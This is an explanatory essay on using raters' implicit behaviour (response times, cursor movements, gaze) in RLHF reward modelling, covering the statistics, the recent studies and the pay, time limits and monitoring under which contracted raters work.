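# Training AI on raters' unreflective behaviour: consent, incentives and manipulation

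## What raters' implicit behaviour is and how it enters AI training

Companies that build chatbots pay people to judge what the chatbots write, and these judgements help to train the next version of the model. Many of these raters, also called annotators or labellers, work online through a contractor or a crowdwork platform, which hands out small paid tasks. Implicit rater behaviour is what raters do while judging that they don't mean as an answer, such as hesitating, scrolling back or looking twice at a paragraph. In recent years researchers have begun to train models on this behaviour, alongside the stated judgements or in place of them.

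Take a single task. The rater sees a question, say how to get red wine out of a wool rug, with two answers side by side. Answer A is four sentences long and answer B runs to a page. The rater reads A, scrolls halfway through B, goes back to A, lets the cursor drift towards the button for B, and after 41 seconds clicks A. In the comment box they type "B is padded". The click and those three words are the stated judgement. The computer can store much more:

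| Trace | What the computer can store | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Seconds from the answers appearing to the click | Two timestamps |
| Cursor path | Position of the pointer, several times a second | A script in the web page |
| Scrolling | Which part of a long answer was on screen, and for how long | The same script |
| Gaze | Estimated point on the screen where the rater is looking | A webcam, software and calibration |
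| Keystrokes | Each key and its timing, deletions included | A script or an installed program |
| Facial expression | Video of the face, or a label such as "frown" | A webcam and a classifier |

Most implicit behaviour can be recorded without a laboratory. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) built a website that records crowdworkers' cursor and gaze about ten times a second, using their own webcams to track gaze. Gaze is harder to record because workers have to calibrate the software at each session and keep their heads inside a green box. The paper mentions facial expressions only as something future assistants might use.

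### From a click to a reward model

Raters' clicks enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks one. Developers collect many of these comparisons. Meta gathered over a million for its chatbot, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Developers then train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers to prompts, so that the answers raters picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. Finally, they have the chatbot write new answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but they rely on the same statistics.

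The usual reason for using comparisons, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

The link between picks and numbers is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

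If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises it to about 73%, and a gap of 2 to about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make raters' actual picks as probable as possible under the formula.

The size of the gap is the preference strength, meaning how much better the rater finds one answer than the other. A single pick does not record it. One rater may find A slightly tidier than B while another thinks B would ruin the rug, but the database records A for both. If a hundred like-minded raters judged the same pair, the proportions could indicate the strength, since a 73 to 27 split points to a gap of about 1. But developers seldom pay for a hundred judgements of one pair. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers usually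 collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. The reward model then has to infer strength from the pattern of picks across different pairs.

Raters who disagree make this worse. Suppose 70 of 100 raters find A better by 1 point on the formula's scale, and the other 30 find B better by 4. The formula predicts about 52 picks for A and 48 for B, so a reward model fitted to them would put A slightly ahead. Averaged over all hundred people, though, B is better by half a point. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, treat this as a basic defect of training on choices alone: even unlimited picks from a mixed crowd need not lead to the answer with the highest average value. (One has to accept that points can be added up across people, which they do and which plenty of economists would not.)

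The obvious way to learn how strongly a rater prefers an answer is to ask. Meta's raters said how much better the preferred answer was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". Lambert notes that some early RLHF work, including Anthropic's, used an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced the ratings to a plain A or B before fitting the reward model. Asking takes extra effort from the rater, and people are not especially good at reporting their own certainty. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used raters' own labels of "slight" and "clear" preference to train a reward model. The gain on an outside benchmark was 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among four raters on the same pair instead gave a gain of 3 points, but it requires paying four raters for each pair.

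### Checking, weighting and replacing

Developers can put a trace such as response time to quite different uses, and the objections to one use often miss the others.

The oldest use of raters' implicit behaviour is to check whether they are working carefully. The recorded behaviour goes into a file on the worker, not into the training data. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes a job on an AI training site whose software treated mouse movement as a sign of work. Sitting still to read a long passage lowered the worker's score, and a score under 65% put the worker at risk of restricted access to tasks. A rater who is misjudged loses money, but the error affects the model only indirectly, through who remains in the pool and which tasks they are willing to take.

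Raters' work can be checked without behavioural traces. In its summary project, OpenAI compared raters' choices with its researchers' own and found that they agreed about 73% of the time across the training data, roughly the rate at which the researchers agreed with one another. OpenAI dismissed its weakest raters, but leaving out data from raters with lower agreement did not improve the reward model, and most other attempts at filtering made it worse. OpenAI had hired and trained these raters itself and paid them by the hour, so the result may well not hold on a platform where strangers rush through tasks. Still, it is a reason to ask for evidence before assuming that closer surveillance of raters improves the model.

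Weighting keeps the stated judgement and uses the trace to decide how much it should count. In the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, a rater who takes 1.2 seconds to choose between one pair of answers and 2.3 seconds on another probably had a stronger preference in the first pair, so training pushes the reward model to score that pair further apart. The method compares times only within one rater's work, because some people are slower than others. It draws on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a limit and triggers a decision, sooner when the options differ a lot. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same theory to let a reward model adjust to a kind of person it was not trained on. Its analysis shows that choices alone are not always enough for this.

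If the trace is wrong, weighting gives a judgement too much or too little influence but doesn't reverse it. This offers only limited protection, because wrong weights can still change the overall result. In the example of the hundred raters, the weights are meant to let 30 strong preferences outvote 70 mild ones, but bad weights could let 30 raters outvote 70 even if their preferences were no stronger.

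Replacing leaves the rater's stated judgement out of the training step. Chang and colleagues used their workers' stated choices to fit a classifier that predicts, mainly from cursor and gaze patterns, which answer a person prefers. They then trained eight small language models on the classifier's predictions instead of on the choices. They needed the choices to learn what a given pattern of reading meant, but once the predictions replaced them, nothing a rater said could correct a misread trace. If the classifier has learned that people spend longer on answers they like, the long scroll through B in the rug example counts in B's favour, even though the rater clicked on A.

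The time a rater spends can be interpreted in two ways. A quick decision suggests a strong preference, while long reading of one answer suggests that the rater likes it. These interpretations are compatible, because the first uses the total time and the second uses how that time is divided between the answers. But a behavioural trace such as time is not a judgement until somebody supplies a theory of what it indicates, and a rater who never sees that theory cannot object to it.

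### Raters, users and recorded employees

A lot of writing on "implicit feedback" is about ordinary users. Search engines have long learned from clicks, and some AI companies now do something similar. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, turns its users' responses into reward and ships a new version of its model as often as every five hours. Cursor measures, among other things, whether the model's edits stay in the code and whether the user writes back dissatisfied. Those users have their own work to finish, and a bad edit sets them back. Raters, by contrast, work for pay on tasks someone else chose, under rules about speed and quality that can change every trace in the table above.

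Chang and colleagues write of "users" throughout, but their participants were raters recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, who had to ask at least three questions and stay at least 90 seconds. Their reading habits may not carry over to someone who opens a chatbot out of curiosity.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta has been logging employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to teach its models to navigate office software. These recordings serve as demonstrations, and the model is supposed to learn to do what the employee did. A rater's cursor movements, by contrast, matter only as a clue to what the rater thought of someone else's text.

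Economists use the term revealed preference for the idea that what people choose shows what they want. Hesitation and gaze fit this idea poorly because it starts from choices among options. In the rug example, the click was a choice, but the length of the pause, 41 seconds rather than 30, was not. Xu, Leandro and colleagues, in *Rushes*, are closer to the economists' sense when they log which branch of an interactive story each player picks and call the result revealed engagement preferences. Even for real choices, the inference is open to dispute, and Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, cites the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 objection that choice and preference are not the same thing. Reading a preference from a pause requires both that contested step from behaviour to preference and a psychological theory of pauses.

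### Why developers want the traces, and how far they have got

Stated judgements are expensive to buy. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for preference data costs around $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks, and expects developers to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality. Ordinary users give feedback without payment, but few do so. Chang and colleagues cite a figure of 1 to 3% who ever press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for feedback annoy people. Echenique and colleagues describe response times, by contrast, as "essentially free to record".

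Saving money is a much stronger reason to collect implicit behaviour from users than from raters. A company with millions of users who give no feedback gains a signal it didn't have. A paid rater has already read both answers, and the click that follows takes a second, so dropping it saves almost nothing. Chang and colleagues' classifier still needs readers, because it works from traces that people produce by reading each new batch of answers. Recording gaze also adds expense, because it requires calibration and some recordings are unusable. The better reason to collect traces from raters is that a click doesn't record how strongly they prefer an answer. That supports using traces to weight the clicks, but hardly to replace them.

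The published work so far is mostly academic and uses little real data. Echenique and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that standard preference datasets do not yet log response times. The best-known early one, from Anthropic, consists of some 160,000 pairs of responses, each marked with the rater's preference, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). Lacking such data, Echenique and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data and on an older experiment about choices over time that involved no chatbot. At least one dataset, MultiPref from the research institute Ai2, does include timings, but they performed poorly when Kaufmann and colleagues used them as a sign of preference strength. One possible reason is that the timings also covered the work of filling in categories and justifications.

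No AI laboratory is known to have trained a reward model on its raters' timing, cursor movements or gaze. This is weak evidence that none does, since Lambert ranks the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the whole process. The closest disclosure comes from Surge AI, which sells human judgements to the leading laboratories. Its chief executive, Edwin Chen, said in an interview for Lenny's Podcast, *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025), that the company looks at its workers' keystrokes and how fast they answer. To check workers on a large scale, it feeds these and thousands of other signals into machine-learning systems that help decide who is good enough for which project. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI, a competitor that captures images of some raters' screens about once a minute,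 says it does not use contributors' personal data to train customers' models.

Moving from checking to weighting would be a small technical step. A supplier that already times its workers' answers to grade them would only have to deliver the times with the labels.

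## What response times, cursor movements and gaze reveal about a preference

Response times are of little use to a developer without a rule for converting them into preference strength. Most of the rules researchers have proposed come from the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff published in 1978 in a paper on memory. Other researchers have since applied the model to choices between foods, between money now and later, and between responses to mobile advertisements.

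### How the drift-diffusion model works

Suppose the rater with the stained rug has read both answers and is deciding between them. The model represents the evidence so far as a single number that starts at zero and drifts upwards if A is the better answer for this rater, or downwards if B is. The drift rate, v, is the difference in value between the two answers, so its size is the preference strength. Random noise also pushes the number up and down. The rater picks A if the number reaches +b before −b, and B if it reaches −b first. The distance b, called the decision boundary, is the amount of evidence the rater waits for before answering.

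For a rater who prefers one option by v, the model gives

P(better option chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

mean choice = tanh(bv)

mean time = (b/v) tanh(bv).

The mean choice is the average of scores of +1 when the rater picks the better option and −1 when they pick the other. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off towards 1. If the rater finds the options equally good, they are equally likely to pick either, and the mean time is b².

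The first line is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with 2bv as the gap between the two scores. A developer who adopts the drift-diffusion model can therefore keep using Bradley–Terry for choices and also predict response times.

Take v = 1 and b = 1. The rater picks the better answer 88% of the time, so the mean choice is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The mean time is also 0.76, in whatever unit makes the noise have a variance of one per unit of time. Dividing the first by the second gives 1, which is v. In general the tanh cancels, and

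mean choice / mean time = v / b.

With b kept at 1, the formulas give these values:

| Preference strength v | Better option chosen | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no better option) | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Between v = 2 and v = 4, the mean response time halves but the choices hardly change, because the rater is already picking the same answer nearly every time. For weak preferences, going from v = 0 to v = 0.5 changes the choices a lot and the mean time very little. Response times should therefore help most with pairs on which everybody agrees, where clicks alone can't distinguish "somewhat better" from "far better".

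Response times can also distinguish raters whose clicks look the same. How often a rater picks the better answer depends only on the product bv, so a rater with v = 0.5 and b = 2 picks it 88% of the time, just like the rater in the example. But this rater is more cautious and has a milder preference, and so takes 3.05 units of time on average, four times as long.

### From one person's choices to a crowd's

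Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, brought this ratio into machine learning. Their system is designed to question one person repeatedly to find their favourite option. For each pair of options, it divides the person's average choice by their average response time, then uses these ratios to estimate how much the person values each feature of the options. In simulations built from three sets of real choices and response times, the system misidentified the favourite less often when it used response times as well as choices. The gain came mainly from strong preferences, as the table above suggests.

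RLHF data look different. Developers usually have one judgement per pair, so there is nothing to average, and their reward models are large neural networks. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapted the idea to these conditions. They first fit a rough reward model to the choices, along with a rough prediction of how long each pair should take. Then they fit the final reward model by minimising the average of

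(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²,

where Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T the observed time, t the predicted time, r₀ the rough score gap and r the gap the final model is learning. If the rater takes exactly as long as predicted, the middle term vanishes and r·t simply has to match the choice. If not, the middle term corrects for the surprise. The point of this construction is that small errors in the two rough guesses almost cancel: an error of a tenth in both leaves an error of the order of a hundredth in the result.

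Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images and got markedly smaller errors than with choices alone. However, they took only the images and prompts from the dataset and simulated both the choices and the response times using the drift-diffusion model. The test therefore shows that the method works if people's behaviour follows that model.

Sawarni and colleagues also assume that everyone shares the same preferences, once the data describe the raters well enough. Echenique and colleagues drop that assumption and make the most ambitious claim of the three. They prove that choices and response times together, unlike choices alone, are enough to recover a population's average preference, even when each judgement comes from a different anonymous person and these people want different things.

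In the previous section's example of a hundred raters, clicks put A slightly ahead although B was better on average. With b = 1, a score gap is twice the drift v, so the seventy raters who preferred A by 1 point have v = 0.5 and the thirty who preferred B by 4 have v = −2. The average drift is −0.25, which favours B. Dividing the crowd's mean choice by its mean time, as one would for a single person, gives about +0.04, which still favours A, because the ratio of two averages is not the average of the ratios.

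Echenique and colleagues instead weight each choice by a function of how long it took. They chose the weights so that, for a person with any drift v, choice times weight averages to v, and they prove that no other smooth weighting does this. Averaging over the crowd then gives the correct average drift, 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.25, without anyone knowing who belongs to which group.

With b = 1, their formula gives a choice that takes 0.25 units of time a weight of about 3. The weight falls to about 1 at 0.5 units, 0.16 at 1 unit, and almost nothing at 2 units. A choice made in 0.25 units therefore counts about nineteen times as much as one made in 1 unit. If quick clicks come from people with strong preferences, this weighting lets the thirty outvote the seventy. But it would also give the most influence to any raters who click quickly because they haven't read the answers.

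The method also has to estimate the boundary, b. It does so from the very fastest responses, which become rarer as the boundary rises. This works only if all raters share one boundary, which is less plausible when they are paid per item.

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem says that no voting rule based only on how people rank the options can meet a short list of reasonable demands. Economists have known since the 1970s that this problem eases if the rule can also compare how much the options matter to different people. Echenique and colleagues propose response time as the measure. But the drift inferred from response times is measured relative to the noise in a person's own decisions, so comparing it between people assumes that their decisions are equally noisy. Somebody who makes up their mind quickly about everything would register as caring deeply about everything. The resulting average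 therefore seems a doubtful measure of the public good, though it may still be better than counting clicks.

### Tests on sums of money and snacks

For a test on real people, Echenique and colleagues used data from an existing experiment in which 98 participants made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one after a delay of between a day and a year. The researchers first estimated each participant's preferences from that person's own choices, about 140 each, and averaged the results. This average, which has one number for money and one for delay, was the target. They then discarded the record of who made each choice, sampled up to 5,000 choices at random, and tried to recover the target from those.

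The researchers scored the result by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point in the same direction. Choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, about 6.5 degrees from the target, while choices with response times reached about 0.998, or about 3.6 degrees. The improvement is small because the ordinary method was already close. Because the researchers built the target from choices, the test shows that response times can make up for missing names, but it can't show that they get closer to what people truly want.

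*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* reports a larger gain on a harder problem. In the study's data, 42 people chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one food at random from the pair they chose. The researchers trained a small language model on most of these people and used it to predict the others' choices from 16 examples. Accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5% when the examples included response times. In simulations with a simpler model, however, response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of people from 78% to 89% but lowered it on familiar kinds from 94% to 88%.

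### Response times for chatbot answers

Raters spend part of their response time perceiving the options rather than weighing them. Psychologists call this part non-decision time, and it is much longer for two chatbot answers than for a sum of money or a picture of a snack. Li and colleagues treat it as a known constant, the same for every pair. Their results were hardly worse when they didn't correct for it, but their data didn't involve reading pages of text. In the rug example, the rater probably spent most of the 41 seconds reading.

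Echenique and colleagues show that if every response time contains the same fixed delay, their basic estimate of the boundary grows without limit as data accumulate. They give a corrected version that also estimates the delay. It works when the delay is the same for every rater and every pair, but reading time varies. For long answers, they suggest treating reading difficulty as another feature that affects the drift. That looks like a poor fit, because an extra term in the drift pushes the rater towards one answer, whereas slow reading delays the choice whichever answer the rater picks.

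Of these studies, only the one by Kaufmann and colleagues used the total response times of real people comparing chatbot answers. Their method, ResponseRank, needs only the order of a rater's times, whereas the drift-diffusion model needs their exact lengths. With simulated times, ResponseRank matched the performance of ordinary training while using 61 to 83% of the data.

The real data came from MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers judged answers to 5,323 prompts. Sorting the pairs into eight groups by length should have removed some of the effect of reading time, but response time still performed poorly. Using agreement among each pair's four raters instead gained 3.0 points on the outside benchmark, RewardBench 2, and took about 30% fewer pairs to reach the ordinary method's score. This suggests that the method can use information about the strength of a preference, but that response times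 in MultiPref carried little of it.

Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the timings were worse because workers had to supply extra ratings and justifications while the clock ran. A plain A-or-B task might give better timings. This is plausible, but nobody has yet published a test that would settle it. Another possible cause, which would be harder to fix, is that crowdworkers' attention wanders. Li and colleagues raise this as a limitation of their own approach. They suggest using eye-tracking to spot unreliable responses, but response times would then no longer be free to collect.

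So far, the evidence that response time measures preference strength comes from choices that people can take in at a glance. Applying the steep weights of Echenique and colleagues to judgements of long answers would be rash until someone shows that fast judgements of long answers reflect strong preferences.

### Where readers look and where they scroll

A rater's total response time doesn't separate reading the two answers from deciding between them. Gaze and cursor movements can at least show which answer the rater spent that time on, and which parts of it.

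The cleanest recordings come from laboratories. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they read and judged chatbot answers, to compare how people read the answers they choose with how they read the ones they reject. A related system, GazeReward, adds gaze measurements to a reward model's input. According to *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026), this made the model's predictions of human preferences more accurate. That paper proposes to refine the method by spreading each gaze measurement unevenly over the neighbouring words, because readers take in more than the exact word they are looking at. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, studied gaze as people compared pairs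 of AI-generated images.

Laboratory eye-tracking equipment is expensive, so some researchers instead use synthetic gaze, which a model generates by predicting where a typical reader would look. This may help a reward model pick out the important words, but it contains no information about what a particular rater thought, because no rater was involved.

Chang and colleagues built a dataset with their recording website, IFLLM, to find out what ordinary equipment could do. It covers 1,336 tasks by 59 Mechanical Turk workers. A worker picked a topic from popular Wikipedia pages that they had probably heard of but didn't know well, and asked one or two chatbots questions about it. In 641 tasks, the worker saw one answer at a time and said whether it was better than the previous one. In the other 695, they saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. The answers came from DeepSeek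 V3, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Claude Sonnet.

To get usable data, the researchers at first admitted only workers with Amazon's "master" status, and later also those with at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% acceptance rate. The gaze software had to reach 70% accuracy in calibration. Of the 83 workers who took part, 39 fell below a threshold for how much gaze the software captured within the answers or how much of the text they looked at. After also reading the summaries that workers wrote at the end, the researchers removed 24 people, whose work made up 9.4% of the tasks. Before these removals, 27 people had done 80% of the work.

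The recordings show that an answer's position and length affected how workers read it. Workers read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. Their gaze concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but on the end of the first line and the start of the next few in the left-hand one. They soon reached the end of short answers and went back over the text, while they lingered near the top of long ones. A reward model trained to treat extra attention as approval, without allowing for these effects, would partly be learning about the layout.

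### How well the traces predicted the clicks

Chang and colleagues next trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many small decision trees, to predict which of the two answers the worker had picked. Its inputs included how long the worker spent on each answer, how far down they read, and the lengths of the question and the answers. The classifier rated an answer as more likely to have been picked if the worker had spent longer on it or read further down it, although the effect of reading further levelled off.

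They compared this with a language model that saw only the text. For the training test, they tuned eight small language models of roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters, using the predictions in place of clicks as the previous section described. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the answers each model gave to 300 questions before and after the preference training, on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Signal | Agreement with workers' clicks | Gain in score after training |
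|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Cursor | 63% | 0.35 |
| Cursor and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' own clicks | – | 0.11 |

Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05. The paper's headline figures, 64% accuracy and a gain of 0.35, come from different classifiers. The classifier that best predicted clicks used both signals, while the one that trained the best chatbots used only the cursor. Training on the cursor improved all eight models, by between 0.17 and 0.68 points, whereas training on the text-only predictions improved five. Cursor training also made answers about a tenth shorter, which somewhat eases the worry that rewarding long reading would teach chatbots to write long answers.

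The difficulty of the task helps explain the low text-only score of 55%. The answers came from capable chatbots and rarely contained an error that a newcomer to the topic would notice. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to guess the workers' preferences from the text, it scored 53%, barely better than chance.

The 64% may also be too high. The researchers fitted the classifier to all the data and kept the 50 most useful measures before splitting the comparisons into parts for training and testing. The selection therefore used answers from the test parts, which tends to raise the measured accuracy. Without that selection the accuracy was 61%, which still beats the text-only model, but by a smaller margin. The same worker's comparisons could also appear in both the training and test parts, so the experiment is better evidence of how the classifier performs on new questions from the same people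 than on new people.

Chang and colleagues suggest that the cursor did better than the eyes because of scrolling. Long answers overflowed their box, so workers had to move the pointer into the box and scroll to read on. The cursor then followed their gaze closely and showed how far they had read. With short answers the pointer could sit anywhere, and the classifier relied more on gaze. Webcam gaze data is also noisy, and the researchers suspect that the combined classifier learned some of this noise, which would explain why adding gaze made the trained chatbots worse at long answers.

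If that's right, the cursor is useful partly because of how this website happened to be laid out. If both answers had fitted on the screen, the workers would have had less reason to move the pointer, and phones don't have one. A developer could design the page so that reading requires scrolling, but a different page might have to be calibrated against clicks separately.

### Whether the traces beat the stated choices

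In the table, training on guesses about workers' preferences, made from their cursor movements, seems to have worked three times as well as training on the preferences they stated by clicking. This is odd, because Chang and colleagues had fitted the cursor-based classifier to those clicks and counted it as an error each time the classifier disagreed with the worker, which happened in about 260 of the 695 comparisons.

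One explanation is that the traces contain information about preferences that the clicks miss. When two answers are about equally good, a worker who must choose may click almost at random, even though the way they read the answers shows a slight preference. The classifier might then remove some of the noise in the clicks.

A more mundane explanation is that the two training runs used different methods. The classifier's predictions include a confidence score, and Chang and colleagues used a training method that gives more weight to the confident ones. Clicks have no confidence score, so they trained on those with a simpler method. They attribute the clicks' poor results to the missing scores. A fairer comparison would keep the worker's click as the label and use the cursor movements only to decide how much weight it gets. They don't report that condition.

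The comparison between cursor and text-only predictions is sounder, since both used the same procedure. Statistically, the 0.23-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it rests on 695 comparisons and a single AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini. The chatbots' gains were therefore measured by a different standard from the classifiers' accuracy, which was based on agreement with workers.

Chang and colleagues checked the AI judge against human raters on a small scale. Pairs of workers scored one model's answers to 30 questions, searching the internet to check the facts. The check covered training with the combined cursor-and-gaze signal, not the cursor-only signal that had produced the large gain. The workers' scores rose by an average of 0.38 points with the combined signal, mainly for relevance and accuracy, with a slight loss of information. Their scores did not improve with text-only training,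 though the paper gives two different figures for the change, −0.05 and −0.41. The AI judge's overall scores for the same questions rose by 0.47 with both methods. The workers therefore favoured the behavioural signal, but their scores are weak support for the AI judge, on which the main result depends.

The experiment suggests that when readers give no verdict, their cursor movements can substitute for one somewhat better than the text alone can. It gives no grounds for overruling a rater who has given a verdict, because the researchers used raters' stated choices as the standard of truth when deciding what each movement meant. If workers had clicked carelessly, the classifier would have learned to reproduce their errors.

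Researchers who use brain signals to infer preferences also rely on asking people what they think. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a system that records electrical activity from the scalp while a person looks at an AI-generated picture, uses it to estimate whether the picture suits them, and has the picture redone accordingly. To test whether this improved the pictures, the researchers asked the viewers to rate them. With one image model, Wanx-v1, the average rating rose from 2.62 to 2.91 out of 5, and the share of pictures people found satisfactory rose from 6.67% to 17.62%. These gains are measured against the model's first attempt, so some of the improvement may come from having more attempts.

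## The pay, time limits and monitoring under which raters work

The experiments described so far recorded volunteers and crowdworkers in academic studies. The raters who train commercial chatbots usually work for a contractor or subcontractor. These companies decide how long a task may take, what to record, and what happens to slow raters. A rater's pauses and cursor movements will therefore depend partly on those rules.

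### Who employs the raters

An AI company typically buys ratings from a vendor, which may hire raters directly, through staffing agencies, or as freelancers on a website. Fraizer's *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (2025) reports that about 1,400 people were rating Google's AI products in May 2025 for GlobalLogic, a vendor owned by Hitachi. Ordinary raters started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually had a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. Raters hired through staffing agencies got around two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the agency took its share. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports at least seven such agencies at GlobalLogic.

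It is unclear who is responsible for these conditions. In the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, raters addressed their demands to GlobalLogic's managers and the head of Google Cloud. Google told Fraizer that the raters "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" (Google's parent company), and that Hitachi is responsible for their working conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment. According to Fortune (2025), the union believes Alphabet should make sure its vendors respect workers' legal rights. Fraizer reports that the US labour board decided in January 2025 that Google jointly employed another group of contractors and so had to bargain with them, but a court nullified the decision in April. A rater who objects to a time limit therefore has to take it up with an agency or vendor that may not have set it.

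Scale AI recruits freelancers through a website called Outlier. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, by the privacy group noyb, puts their number at more than 900,000 and lists Meta, OpenAI and Google among the customers. The freelancers mostly don't know which customer they are working for. Projects have code names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics, and one language specialist interviewed for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* said that Outlier strictly forbids freelancers to discuss their guesses about who the customer is.

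### Pay and unpaid time

The fullest US figures come from a survey by AWU-CWA, the union of workers at Alphabet and its contractors, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. Most of the common job titles in the sample involve rating or training AI, but it also includes content writers and safety evaluators.

The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. The hourly median was $21 for full-time employees, $20.50 for independent contractors and $14.60 for part-time employees, the largest group. The contractors' rate looks better than it is, because US law doesn't guarantee them a minimum wage or overtime pay.

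Of the raters surveyed, 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid them for this time. A rater on the median wage and hours effectively earns $13.59 an hour after three unpaid hours of waiting a week, and $11.76 after eight. Unpaid training and qualification tests lower this further, and 53% said they were not paid for the time they spent on tests.

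These percentages describe 160 people and can't be projected onto all American raters. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and passed it through workers' networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to see it and answer. Some of the figures are based on very few replies. The contractors' median wage, for example, comes from 21 people. The union is also campaigning for higher pay. The survey is better evidence that certain practices exist than of how common they are. AlgorithmWatch's reporters heard about the same unpaid training and expiring tasks when they interviewed more than 50 data workers on four continents, though they too relied on whoever was willing to talk.

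### What happens when a task takes too long

Some vendors pay by the hour. Others pay per item, a fixed sum for each finished task, as requesters on Amazon Mechanical Turk do. A common compromise is to pay by the hour but give each task an "average estimated time", or AET, which the rater should not exceed. What this does to earnings depends on the details. Suppose the rate is $15 an hour and the estimate is five minutes:

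| Arrangement | Pay if the rater takes 3 minutes | Pay if the rater takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly, no limit | $0.75 | $2.50 |
| Per item, at $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Hourly, capped at the estimate | $0.75 | $1.25 |
| Hourly, and the task expires after 8 minutes | $0.75 | Nothing |

Paying raters per item rewards speed. Under a capped hourly wage, a rater earns no more on a task by finishing it early, but isn't paid for time beyond the cap. If a task can expire, a rater who works carefully risks losing all the pay for it.

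A rater at Telus, another of Google's vendors, described a similar capped wage to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. The rater had to check that a YouTube video broke no rules. The video might last three hours, but the estimated time for the task was five minutes, and the rater believed that anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. On some Outlier projects, tasks expire. One former worker there had two hours to provoke an AI system into misbehaving, and would earn nothing if it did not misbehave in that time. On other projects, according to AlgorithmWatch, raters who run over can continue at a reduced rate, and lose all payment only if they also exceed the extra time.

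Of the people surveyed, 69% had to meet an average estimated time, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% sometimes skipped or escalated tasks because of the time limit, and 33% did so every week. One former Outlier worker recalled having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. The question about the wool rug would fit easily into five minutes, so such a limit is hardest to meet for long answers and claims that need checking.

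In September 2025 GlobalLogic raters told the Guardian and WIRED that the time limits on their tasks had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, and to five on one project. A fact-checker who worked on Google projects through another contractor, Digitive, told the union's researchers that she also had five minutes for each task and was closely monitored. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater and union member, said in a video interview that when raters didn't know something, managers wanted them to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, and move on rather than spend an hour on their own research. If this was usual, some of the supposedly human feedback on Google's AI came from Gemini.

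Some of the pressure comes from competition between vendors. A Digitive worker recalled that the man in charge of Google's rating projects told staff at a meeting to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet won the next project.

### Raters outside the United States

Most data labellers live in low-wage countries, according to research by the sociologist Antonio Casilli that AFP reported. They are generally between 18 and 30 and earn little for their level of education. A 2023 Time investigation, cited by Fraizer, found that OpenAI had paid Kenyan contractors less than $2 an hour to identify violent and abusive text.

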